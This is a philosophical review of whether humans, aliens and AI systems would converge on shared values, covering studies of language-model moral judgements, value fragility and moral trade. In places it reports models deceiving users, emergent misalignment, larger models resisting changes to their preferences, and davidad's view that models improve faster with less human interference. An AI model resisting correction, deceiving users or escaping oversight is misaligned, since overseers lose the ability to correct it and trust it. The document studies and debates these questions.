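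Others reply that the disagreement between modern and ancient Romans is poor evidence of what reflection alone would do, because conquest, trade, migration and chance also change people's values. If one country conquers another, the losers' great-grandchildren may grow up with the winners' values, even if no argument would have persuaded the losers.

The answer probably depends on why the Roman held his views. If he accepted slavery because he believed slaves were incapable of running their own lives, better information could change his mind. If he admired conquest for its own sake and thought the defeated deserved whatever happened to them, he might have no factual mistake to correct. He might also have other values, such as fairness among citizens, that he could extend to slaves, as John Newton seems to have done with his standard of impartiality. But he could instead decide that fairness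 is only for Romans.

Whether the Roman would end up with values similar to ours also depends on the method of extrapolation. A method that starts only from what all human minds have in common will make his values and ours similar almost automatically, but one that starts from each person's own commitments may not.

### From human history to other minds

History gives some support to the idea that human moral views can change a great deal and that people from very different traditions can come to agree on some things. For example, nearly everyone now condemns slavery, including the descendants of people who practised it. Whatever caused this change, it shows that people can abandon their ancestors' values.

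It is much harder to infer from the historical record what would happen elsewhere, because human societies did not change independently. Countries that abolished the slave trade under British pressure, for example, did not reach that decision on their own. If all the world's abolitions are connected, they are closer to one observation than to nearly two hundred. To test whether history tends towards liberalism, we would want to compare several planets whose inhabitants had never met.

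If true, Huemer's explanation would apply to more species than rival explanations would. He thinks we know moral truths the way we know mathematical ones, so any species that can reason about mathematics might be able to discover them. But his mechanism also requires individuals who differ in how biased they are, and a society that listens to the less biased ones. A hive of nearly identical sisters might produce few reformers and ignore those it had. If the liberal trend came instead from industrial economies or from oppressed groups demanding their rights, other species would share it only if they had similar economies or conflicts.

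Liberalism in Huemer's sense is also mainly about how people should treat one another, so two civilisations could both become liberal and their citizens could still vote to use their resources for completely different ends.

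## Do language models point to a common idea of the good?

People can now question minds that aren't human. Lazar points out in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that, until recently, humans were the only morally competent agents anyone knew of. Language models may give philosophers a second kind. Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models that learned in different ways ended up representing those concepts similarly. A researcher can also ask the same model the same question a thousand times, change its instructions or give it longer to think. This is closer to Gloor's experiment with copies of a person than anything we can do with people.

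Some writers expect language models to agree about goodness because they think it is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because the structure of the world makes it useful. Temperature is probably one. A single number summarises the motion of countless molecules well enough to predict whether water will freeze, so alien scientists would have the same reason to use it as we do. They would be unlikely to share a concept like football's offside rule, which people invented for a particular game.

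### Why davidad changed his mind twice

The researcher John Wentworth introduced the idea of a natural abstraction, and davidad applies it to goodness. For davidad, the good is what the largest coalition of distant minds would favour. In the dialogue by Vals and davidad, he explains that around 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he thought minds were naturally drawn towards a value something like "sophistication". After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, davidad realised that a machine could acquire dangerous strategic skills without any wisdom, and the idea of a paperclip maximiser began to seem more coherent to him.

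Language models changed his mind again. He still thinks a system can be strategically skilled without being moral, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a very capable one involves having it learn nearly every human concept and make those concepts more coherent. He thinks it matters that language models absorb human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals, whereas AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned only to win.

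In a 2026 exchange, davidad defends this view against Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development (davidad and Alfour, in *Dialogue*). He says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models grasped what it is to be good, "rather than merely mirroring human values". He doesn't claim that they always act on that understanding. A student who understands differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam, but they differ from the mistakes of a student who doesn't, and practice is more likely to fix them. Davidad expects models that reflect on and improve themselves to get closer to the good, and to do so faster if humans interfere less.

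As further evidence, davidad cites experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts misbehaving in many others. He infers that models could generalise good behaviour just as broadly. The experiments suggest that models connect many kinds of bad behaviour, but models could have learned those connections from human writing, which includes many stories about villains.

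### Alfour's objections

Alfour thinks that neither humans nor models have found any such concept. He says our morals work tolerably well close to ordinary experience and fail badly outside it. If morality were like computing integrals, we would have an agreed definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. This is a fair answer, since the lack of a finished theory doesn't show there is nothing to find.

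When asked what would change his mind, Alfour lists reliable solutions to coordination problems, knowledge of how to bring up children well, and widely accepted answers to questions such as abortion and euthanasia. davidad predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will largely disappear by 2032. That prediction is specific enough to check, but people might agree by then only because they have all been consulting the same few models. Alfour explicitly excludes agreement that spreads this way.

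He also objects that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, which is only partly right. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put ten moral questions to five models in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of them. Larger changes to the prompt have more effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements match human ones well in some languages and poorly in others, and that giving a model a persona shifts them further. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that a 171-word prompt with Buddhist themes changed models' answers on more than half of the positions in a survey of worldviews. An actor can play a murderer without approving of murder, so these shifts don't prove that a model has no view of its own. But they make it hard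 to tell which of its answers express any such view.

Alfour also worries about the people who question the models. People adapt to anything they spend long enough with, and those who get nothing they like from models stop using them, so people with thousands of hours of experience are a selected group whom the models have influenced. davidad thinks some people with over 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours, and he says that talking to models about a natural abstraction of good restored his confidence in it. He takes the problem seriously and says he would have avoided models if he had cared only about the soundness of his own beliefs. He also wants some people to remain uninfluenced.

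His interpretation of the models' behaviour is also hard to test. He agrees that they often deceive users, but he blames hostile instructions and the way companies train them to write code. He attributes their good behaviour to their grasp of the good, though someone else could attribute both the deception and the good behaviour to training.

### Do more capable models want more similar things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely 23 language models agree in their preferences. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made it choose the one it preferred. From many such choices, with the order of the options reversed half the time, they calculated each model's score for every outcome. They then compared the models' lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional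 and −1 when they are exactly opposed. If one model's scores for three outcomes are 3, 1 and −4 and another's are 2, 2 and −4, the similarity is about 0.96.

More capable models had more similar preferences, even across different developers, as davidad's view predicts.

But part of the increase could come from better measurement. Weaker models answer less consistently, so their scores contain more noise, which lowers the measured correlation between models. Suppose the underlying preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If half the variation in each model's scores is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72. The models would seem to have converged even though their preferences were equally close all along.

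It also matters which values the models converge on. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which davidad would welcome. But the models' political preferences clustered towards the left of American politics, which looks more like the influence of particular texts than the discovery of a universal concept. GPT-4o, one of the more capable models, made choices implying that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences. If that trend continued, further reflection might improve their values less than davidad hopes.

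Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether the models have coherent preferences at all. If a model prefers saving a forest to winning a prize, it should still prefer saving the forest when the forest contains more wildlife. To test this, they took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had each model choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. This gave 3,000 series per model, each comparing the seven versions of one outcome with the same alternative. A series passed if the model was never less likely to choose a more desirable version than a less desirable one.

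| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, but the largest model still did worse than the middle one, which counts against the idea that coherent values emerge as models grow. Reasoning helped at every size. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with itself, not whether models agreed with each other, so a model with consistently cruel values would pass. Their results still bear on agreement between models, because two models can't share a value that neither holds consistently.

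### Does reasoning bring models together?

Madur tested this more directly by giving 100 moral scenarios to models from five developers, with their reasoning modes turned off and then on. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

The overall figure doesn't show that reasoning increased agreement on the disputed scenarios. Without reasoning, the five models all gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21, including torture in a ticking-bomb case and autonomous weapons. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten of the 21 scenarios and fell on four.

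Madur calls this result suggestive, because it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so some of the disagreement was probably accidental and would have disappeared if the models had simply answered again. Conversely, a model now dissented on four of the scenarios where all the models had agreed. Some models also reasoned very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

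The models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash described about 59% of its judgements as utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 favoured duties and rules. Models that agree about familiar cases might therefore disagree about unfamiliar ones, where the two kinds of reasoning lead to different verdicts.

A longer process of self-revision had no clearer effect. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their behavior. Each model could test its drafts in conversation, keep revising or declare itself finished. In a third of the 54 runs the models had no assigned goal, and in the rest their task was to become happier or better. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power as a value.

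But those three values were already in the first drafts, so revision didn't produce the agreement. The final prompts also still reflected which model had written them. Stroganov measured overlap as the number of value terms two prompts shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. It averaged 0.59 between prompts by the same model and 0.48 between prompts by different models. Stroganov could still question five of the models afterwards, and each had ended up closer to the values it expressed without revision than to any other model's. Every run started with an empty prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to models that began with deliberately different values.

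Conversation may have stronger effects. When two copies of a model talk freely to each other, they sometimes drift into profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, a state Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that several models reached it within 60 messages and gave their safest answers afterwards. davidad could take this as a sign of where reflection leads. However, Lopez-Sola and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that such conversations settle into different states for different models. Two speakers who have learned to be warm and agreeable might also end up praising each other without discovering anything.

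### The models are not independent witnesses

Language models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned independently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains much of the convergence they found. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training mainly on English text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, and that the tilt may persist even in models that learn from many languages.

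The models have also been trained in similar ways. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty is one of the three values that Stroganov's models had in common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) argue that this further training largely explains why more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, and that an equally capable model without it doesn't match them as well.

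Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models from six developers whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models were gloomier than people on all four questions. The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1 70B from before and after the further training. The earlier version was within the human range on goodness, safety and aliveness, while the later one was significantly gloomier on all three and close to the eight models. This is only one pair, and it concerns beliefs about the world more than values, but it suggests that similar training can push models towards the same view even when, presumably, nobody intended to teach it.

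Despite this shared training, the eight models agreed on only about half of the positions in the separate survey of worldviews. One of their largest disagreements was over whether morality has a transcendent source, and only the two Chinese models endorsed collectivism. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly finds that further training makes each model's values more tightly clustered but moves different models in different directions.

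davidad could reply that overlapping texts don't make the agreement worthless. Human writing contains every kind of moral view, including a great deal of cruelty and bad argument, and Lazar wonders why models learn good moral reasoning from it at all. Perhaps good reasoning is easier to learn because it is more coherent. To support this, one would need to see models picking out the same values before any developer had trained them to behave well. They would also need to be doing more than repeating the respectable opinions in their texts. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas and suspects "moral ventriloquism", in which training gives models the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. In some models, the stated justification didn't even fit the choice.

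Even if davidad is right about language models, his account may not extend to many other minds. He thinks reflection leads to the good only from starting points that contain a lot of information, perhaps gigabits, and that human writing happens to supply it. On this view, hardly any minds start in the right place if we weight them by simplicity. The share could be much larger if we weight them by how often evolution produces them, but only if other species' histories and literatures would also supply a starting point that leads to the good. We can't learn whether they would from models trained on human writing.

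### What would an independent test look like?

A better experiment would start with models trained on separate bodies of writing, by peoples who had little contact with each other. Instructing an existing model to value honour or pleasure would not be enough, because it might drift back towards the values it had already learned from its training text. Researchers would also have to leave out the usual training in good conduct, or give each model a different kind. Then they could give all the models the same facts, let each revise its values for a long time by its own standards, and measure whether the models' values became more alike.

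The questions would have to be new, because models may have memorised the accepted answers to famous dilemmas. Madur raises this concern about the scenarios on which all five models agreed. The questions would also have to be about ends rather than means, because almost any agent would want means such as knowledge and security.

All of these models would still have learned from humans. To study other minds, researchers would need learners that had never encountered human writing, perhaps populations of agents that develop their own language in simulated worlds. AlphaZero learned without human examples and acquired no morality, but it wasn't a fair test because it had a fixed goal, no society and no way to reflect on its actions. The agents would need goals they could revise, and their worlds would have to differ enough that shared surroundings couldn't explain any agreement. If the agents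 all came to respect promises, the advantages of cooperation could explain it. The evidence would be stronger if agents in many different worlds came to care about creatures that could do nothing for them.

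## How exact would the agreement have to be?

Suppose such an experiment showed that very different minds end up agreeing about most questions of value. How much that would matter depends on how much value would be lost through the remaining disagreements. The convergence thesis requires only approximate agreement, but we could measure closeness in two ways. We could compare descriptions of the two sets of values and count the differences, or we could ask how good one party's ideal world would be by the other party's standards. Two civilisations whose values differ in only one item out of a hundred could still be very far apart by the second measure.

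### When one missing value spoils the rest

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings humans enjoy, but doesn't care what they are about, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
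- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

He doesn't think every omission would do this much damage, only that several would. He also doesn't want the future to look human. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't imagine, but he points out that welcoming them is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't share.

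Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, even though trying new things is useful. Most goal-maximisers, he says, would explore only while they expected to find something better, and then repeat the best thing they had found. A traveller with 30 dinners to eat in a city might similarly try six restaurants and eat the other 24 dinners at the best one. He thinks evolution happened to give us a further preference for novelty for its own sake.

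How much is lost when a value is missing depends on how the values combine. Suppose a civilisation can divide 10 units of effort between pleasure and novelty, and judges the result by multiplying the two. Its best world has 5 units of each, for a value of 25. A second civilisation cares only about pleasure and puts all 10 units into it. By the first civilisation's standards, that world is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Earlier, when each civilisation had only 2 units of pleasure and 2 of novelty, they would have agreed that another unit of pleasure was an improvement. But if the first civilisation adds the two values instead of multiplying them, the second's world is worth 10, which is as good as any world the first could make.

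In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith notes an objection by the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of small difference. Removing all consciousness, for instance, is hardly a slight adjustment. Carlsmith then looks for a more general argument, and the best candidate he finds is a problem called extremal Goodhart. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree closely about ordinary options, but a very powerful agent searches a far larger range for the highest-scoring option, and most of that range is nothing like the cases where the two scores agreed. For example, exam marks are a fair guide to understanding among ordinary pupils, but a pupil who will do anything for marks may memorise a stolen answer sheet.

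Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two scores diverge. Some scores may stay close even at the extremes, as in the example where pleasure and novelty add together.

### Agreeing on twenty questions

Suppose two civilisations each answer 20 questions about value, with a 90% chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. To have an even chance of complete agreement, they would need about a 97% chance of agreeing on each question.

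On average they disagree about two questions. Suppose each disagreement removes a fixed share of whatever value is left, by one civilisation's standards, in the world the other would create. The first civilisation can then expect the following:

| Share of value lost with each disagreement | Expected value of the other's ideal world |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 12% |

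The amount of agreement is the same in every row. Agreement of 90% is nearly as good as complete agreement if a miss does little damage, but it usually leaves nothing of value if a miss destroys everything.

Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. A civilisation that decides animals matter is more likely to decide that digital minds matter too. In the extreme case, one underlying outlook settles all 20 questions, and the two civilisations agree on everything 90% of the time. But 90% may be far too generous for a question with thousands of possible answers, and there may be many more than 20 questions.

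### Is a very good future a narrow target?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend a version of the fragility claim. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve, meaning at least as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They argue that very few futures are mostly great, so people are unlikely to reach one unless they aim for it.

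They start with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with nature restored. It could still have flaws that its inhabitants never noticed. If a world is better with more happy people in it, a hundred billion may be far too few. People might own digital minds that are much worse off than they could be. The inhabitants might pursue bliss and neglect friendship and knowledge, or do the opposite. They might also ban the best experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

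MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of factors like these. In their simplest model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73 and is also worth about 3%. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, a typical future might be worth around 10<sup>-20</sup> of a near-best one. So the result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows.

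Forethought tries to make multiplication plausible by comparing the future to a life in which everything goes well except that the person has chronic pain or severe depression. Either problem can make a life much worse and may also spoil the person's enjoyment of everything else. But many people with chronic pain have lives they are very glad to live. The comparison supports the idea that goods interact, but not the idea that losing one usually destroys nearly all the value of the others.

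MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from the general form of moral views. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because we could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and the best way may be far better than almost all others. As a hint of this, they cite a survey in which more than half the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though people's memories of intensity are weak evidence about how best to use a galaxy's resources.

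Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that value has a ceiling and that the common-sense utopia already gets close to it. Forethought replies that many such views still make a mostly great future hard to reach, for a different reason. Suppose one solar system of good things gets us halfway to the ceiling, one solar system of bad things gets us equally far towards a floor, and we calculate the two amounts separately before adding them. Then a civilisation that filled 10<sup>22</sup> stars with good things and one star with bad things would lose half the achievable value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling makes small amounts of bad matter less, but it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it, would become mostly great if we added one pleasant solar system.

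Anyone who accepts the narrow-target claim should also prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Forethought admits that this is counterintuitive. People's feelings about such gambles are some of the best evidence of how they value the outcomes, so someone who still rejects this one after long reflection may have values that are easier to satisfy. Rough agreement would then be enough for that person, but they would also have less need for others to share their values.

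### If there is a moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the widespread, accurate and motivational convergence Forethought asks for is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

If moral realism is true, careful thinkers have something to agree on. But the moral truth may be far from anything people now want, and could seem weird or even alien to them. If believing something is right automatically gives people some motivation to do it, they may prefer not to find out what is right, as some people avoid being lectured about how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, as many people do who think they should give more. Even with plenty of time to explain, it may be hard to convince people. Forethought asks us to imagine persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy is important.

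The priest shows how hard it is to skip the intermediate steps, but his descendants took those steps over the next 4,500 years. A truth that would repel us might seem reasonable to people who had already accepted everything leading up to it. A whole civilisation would also find it hard to avoid a truth, because its members would need to suspect what the truth was and stop anyone curious from finding out and telling their children.

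Someone a million times richer than people today might spend almost everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly, because a person can use only so much food and housing. Forethought accepts that people will spend most of their resources on wants that are hard to satisfy, but doubts that these wants will be moral. For example, some people may want endless copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rivals.

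As evidence, Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence, as Forethought says. Billionaires reinvest much of their income, so gifts may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Also, no one is yet rich enough to run out of things to want.

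### If there is no moral truth

If moral realism is false, what is good may depend on what each person would want on reflection. People should then find it easier to care about the good, but they have less reason to agree about it. Forethought argues that ethics contains many free parameters, meaning questions that consistency and factual knowledge don't settle.

Two people who both became classical utilitarians would want the world to contain as much pleasure, minus pain, as possible. They would still have to decide what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Parfit thought that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, hearing music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy had no distinctive quality in common. If he was right, each utilitarian could fill a galaxy with the experience they considered best, and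 each could consider the other's galaxy mostly wasted. Forethought says there are so many possible experiences that shared human preferences are very unlikely to lead both people to the same one.

Some of these questions, such as which physical systems feel anything, may have factual answers that both utilitarians would learn. They might also settle which experiences are best by measuring how strongly each one attracts the mind that has it. Forethought objects that people often value experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as leaving their comfort zone, and can crave experiences they think worthless. This is a good objection to treating attraction as everyone's standard, but it is weaker against two people who already agree that only pleasure matters.

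A utilitarian who realised that the choice between two kinds of pleasure was arbitrary might decide to value both. Two people who reasoned this way would each see a lot of value in the other's galaxies. But nothing forces them to value both kinds, and the choice of how to weight them would also be arbitrary.

Perhaps people will also want others' wishes to be fulfilled. In the discussion of Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one contributor predicts that extrapolating his values alone would give the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because he would choose to take everyone else's into account. Forethought thinks such goodwill gives some reason to expect agreement, but warns that reflection may change people as much as growing up does. Counting on their future goodwill might be like a six-year-old's confidence that he and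 a classmate will be best friends forever. People would also need wants of their own, because if each of two people wanted only what the other wanted, neither would have anything to pursue.

In an earlier book, MacAskill put the future's expected value, assuming that humanity survives, at under 1% of its potential. The arguments about convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5–10%. This is an average over many possible futures, not the probability that values converge. For example, the expected value would be 5% if there were a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one, or if the future were certain to be 5% as good as the best.

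### Are other humans any closer than aliens?

Yudkowsky warns against leaving the future to minds that don't share human values. Carlsmith asks why this warning shouldn't apply to other humans as well. Some of his friends wouldn't mind repeating one perfect experience forever, or living in a machine that gave them only the feeling of success. If they still thought so on reflection, they would be no better than paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

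People whose views seem much closer could have the same problem. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, may read the same blogs and think in similar ways. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves over slightly different kinds of optimal pleasure.

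Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be tangled systems without a clear goal, whose eventual values depend on how they happen to sort out their internal conflicts. Carlsmith thinks that this sounds rather like us, and that the world doesn't correct our values as it does our false beliefs. He calls convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. If even the smallest difference in values were fatal, I couldn't trust my own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change my values. The only safe dictator would be me at this exact moment, and Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to be disastrous, we may also have overestimated the danger of some differences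 between humans and AIs.

If value is fragile, the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs is harder to defend. In the earlier example of distances between values, two humans started 1 unit apart and counted as agreeing if they ended up within 10 units of each other. If they instead had to end up within 0.01 units, their initial similarity would no longer be enough, and they would have to move a hundred times closer together to agree.

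MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought conclude that people's values would converge only if something about the world itself caused it, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or experiences that reveal their own value. Either would probably affect many aliens and AIs too. So MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely that hardly anyone converges, or that a large share of all three groups do, than that only people do.

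This is a good argument against relying on human similarity alone, but the pull could come from human nature instead of the world. All humans might have a few strong dispositions that reflection makes dominant. In that case humans could reach exactly the same values, while aliens with other dispositions could reach different ones. And if value isn't very fragile, human similarity may be enough.

### What would aliens do with the universe?

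Soares and Bensinger are less pessimistic about humans than the fragility argument might suggest. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares guesses that a universe run by a random evolved alien species would be much better than an empty one, but tentatively suspects it would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never built superintelligent machines.

Soares expects some aliens to convert galaxies into unconscious things that we would find uninteresting. Others might pursue ends we had never imagined but would be glad to see someone pursue, and many would fall somewhere in between. A lot depends on whether they are conscious. Soares puts the odds that many advanced species are conscious at only about one to two or one to three. Someone who thinks consciousness evolves more often should expect better outcomes from aliens, but also worse ones, since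 only conscious beings can suffer.

Partial agreement with human values could be worse than none. A paperclip maximiser would not create suffering for its own sake, but an alien that shared many of our concerns might. Soares still guesses that overlap with human values does more good than harm.

Soares would also value aliens who didn't value him. He imagines ant-like people who would kill humans and lay eggs in their bodies if they safely could, and who trade with humans only because they can't. Humans could be fond of them anyway. Soares takes this to show that broad concern for other minds is a human value that not every mind shares. It also means that a species can be pleased that another exists even if the two disagree deeply, so it depends less on convergence.

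### Trade instead of agreement

People who never agree may still get most of what they want by trading. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Forethought calls this moral trade and believes it is a more realistic route to a very good future than universal agreement. It could work even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, found the correct view and wanted to act on it.

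Trade works best when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else, while a few total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies we can reach, both groups get nearly everything they want.

When both sides always want more, they gain less from trade. Suppose a hedonist and someone who values only wisdom each control one galaxy. If they fill both with beings that are blissful and wise, and each considers the result 90% as good as their own ideal, each gets the equivalent of 1.8 galaxies instead of 1. Two such traders can at most double what they had. They may gain nothing if their aims are similar but incompatible, as when two people both value worship but have different gods. So trade helps least when each side has precise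 and unlimited wants, which is also when disagreement does the most harm.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture some unless he pays her. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If bad things matter only as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its potential. If they matter 100 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than extinction. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, though it may be hard to write laws that reliably do so.

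### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could bring much larger gains. In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 and a flourishing galaxy at 1, whoever owns it.

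If they act separately, they all make copies of themselves, and each gets 1,000. If they all create flourishing civilisations, each gets 1,000,000, because everyone values all million galaxies. Nearly selfish people would therefore devote everything to a shared aim, provided they could trust one another to take part. But each has a reason not to take part, since someone who secretly filled one galaxy with copies of himself would get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999.

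Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. Voluntary contracts are harder to design. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one stubborn person can block it. If it needs only 90%, many people will leave the signing to others. With advanced technology, some might change their own values so that nobody would expect them to contribute. People who accept acausal cooperation would be less tempted to do this, because they would expect others who reason the same way to make the same choice.

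Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be widely distributed, but under governments that can tax. A dictator who owned a million galaxies would value them at a billion if he filled them with copies of himself and at only a million if he made them flourish, so he would make the copies. But this result depends on what people want. People today often give away a fixed share of their income regardless of how much good each dollar does, and such people wouldn't contribute more just because others had joined them. If each person's desire for copies of themselves is easy to satisfy, a dictator might spend more on shared aims than a million people would.

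This kind of trade needs some agreement, though much less than the convergence thesis claims. The trade makes the overlap between people's values matter far more than its small weight in each person's life would suggest. But the free parameters are a problem here too. If everyone values flourishing but has a slightly different idea of it, and value is fragile, there may be no single thing for them all to fund. In the example, a person gains from joining only if the group that shares exactly the same aim has more than 1,000 members.

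People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as an equal benefit to the world. Joining a billion fellow nationalists is then worth more to them than joining ten billion people worldwide, since 100 × 1 billion is more than 10 billion. Widely shared aims also needn't be good. Enough people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, for example.

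### Should we act as if values converge?

Forethought argues against the idea that you should seek as much power as possible if value is fragile and nobody else will end up sharing your values. Its reason is that more is at stake if values do converge.

Suppose first that different minds don't reach the same ultimate values. You have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. If you spent your life seeking power and increased your share a hundredfold, you would raise the future's value to one millionth of that amount.

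Now suppose that values converge widely, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future will be worth 10% of its potential if it does. If your work raised that 10% by ten millionths, you would add 0.8 × 0.00001, or eight millionths, to the future's expected value. That is about eight times what you would have gained by seeking power. With these figures, you should act as if values converge if you think the chance that they do is more than about 11%. If your work achieved only a tenth as much, that threshold would rise to about 56%.

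The comparison assumes that we can measure both cases on the same scale. The best future is one that many minds would endorse if values converge, but the one you would choose if they don't, and there is no obvious reason to count those two futures as equally valuable. *No Easy Eutopia* compares several ways of putting different moral views on one scale, and finds that the choice of method can change which of two policies looks better. MacAskill prefers to give more weight to the case in which values converge, because he thinks he would then be more likely to have strong wishes about the whole cosmos. Someone who cared mainly about their own community could reasonably give that case less weight.

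The argument also fails for people who already have a lot of power. A ruler who controls a tenth of the world could gain far more than a millionth by seizing the rest. Forethought acknowledges this exception. It is serious because the decisions of such people matter most.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks we should focus less on the possibility that even humans don't converge. In that case, he argues, his own values tomorrow might lead somewhere different from his values today, so saving the world would probably not produce anything close to his ideal. One commenter replied that people's reflective values would still resemble their present ones to some degree, that those values might be partly selfish, and that trade could give everyone much of what they wanted. The commenter also doubted that we should treat convergence as an ordinary gamble, like a coin toss. If reflection leads minds to the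 same values, that may be as fixed as a fact of mathematics, and decision theorists disagree about how to weigh stakes in such cases.

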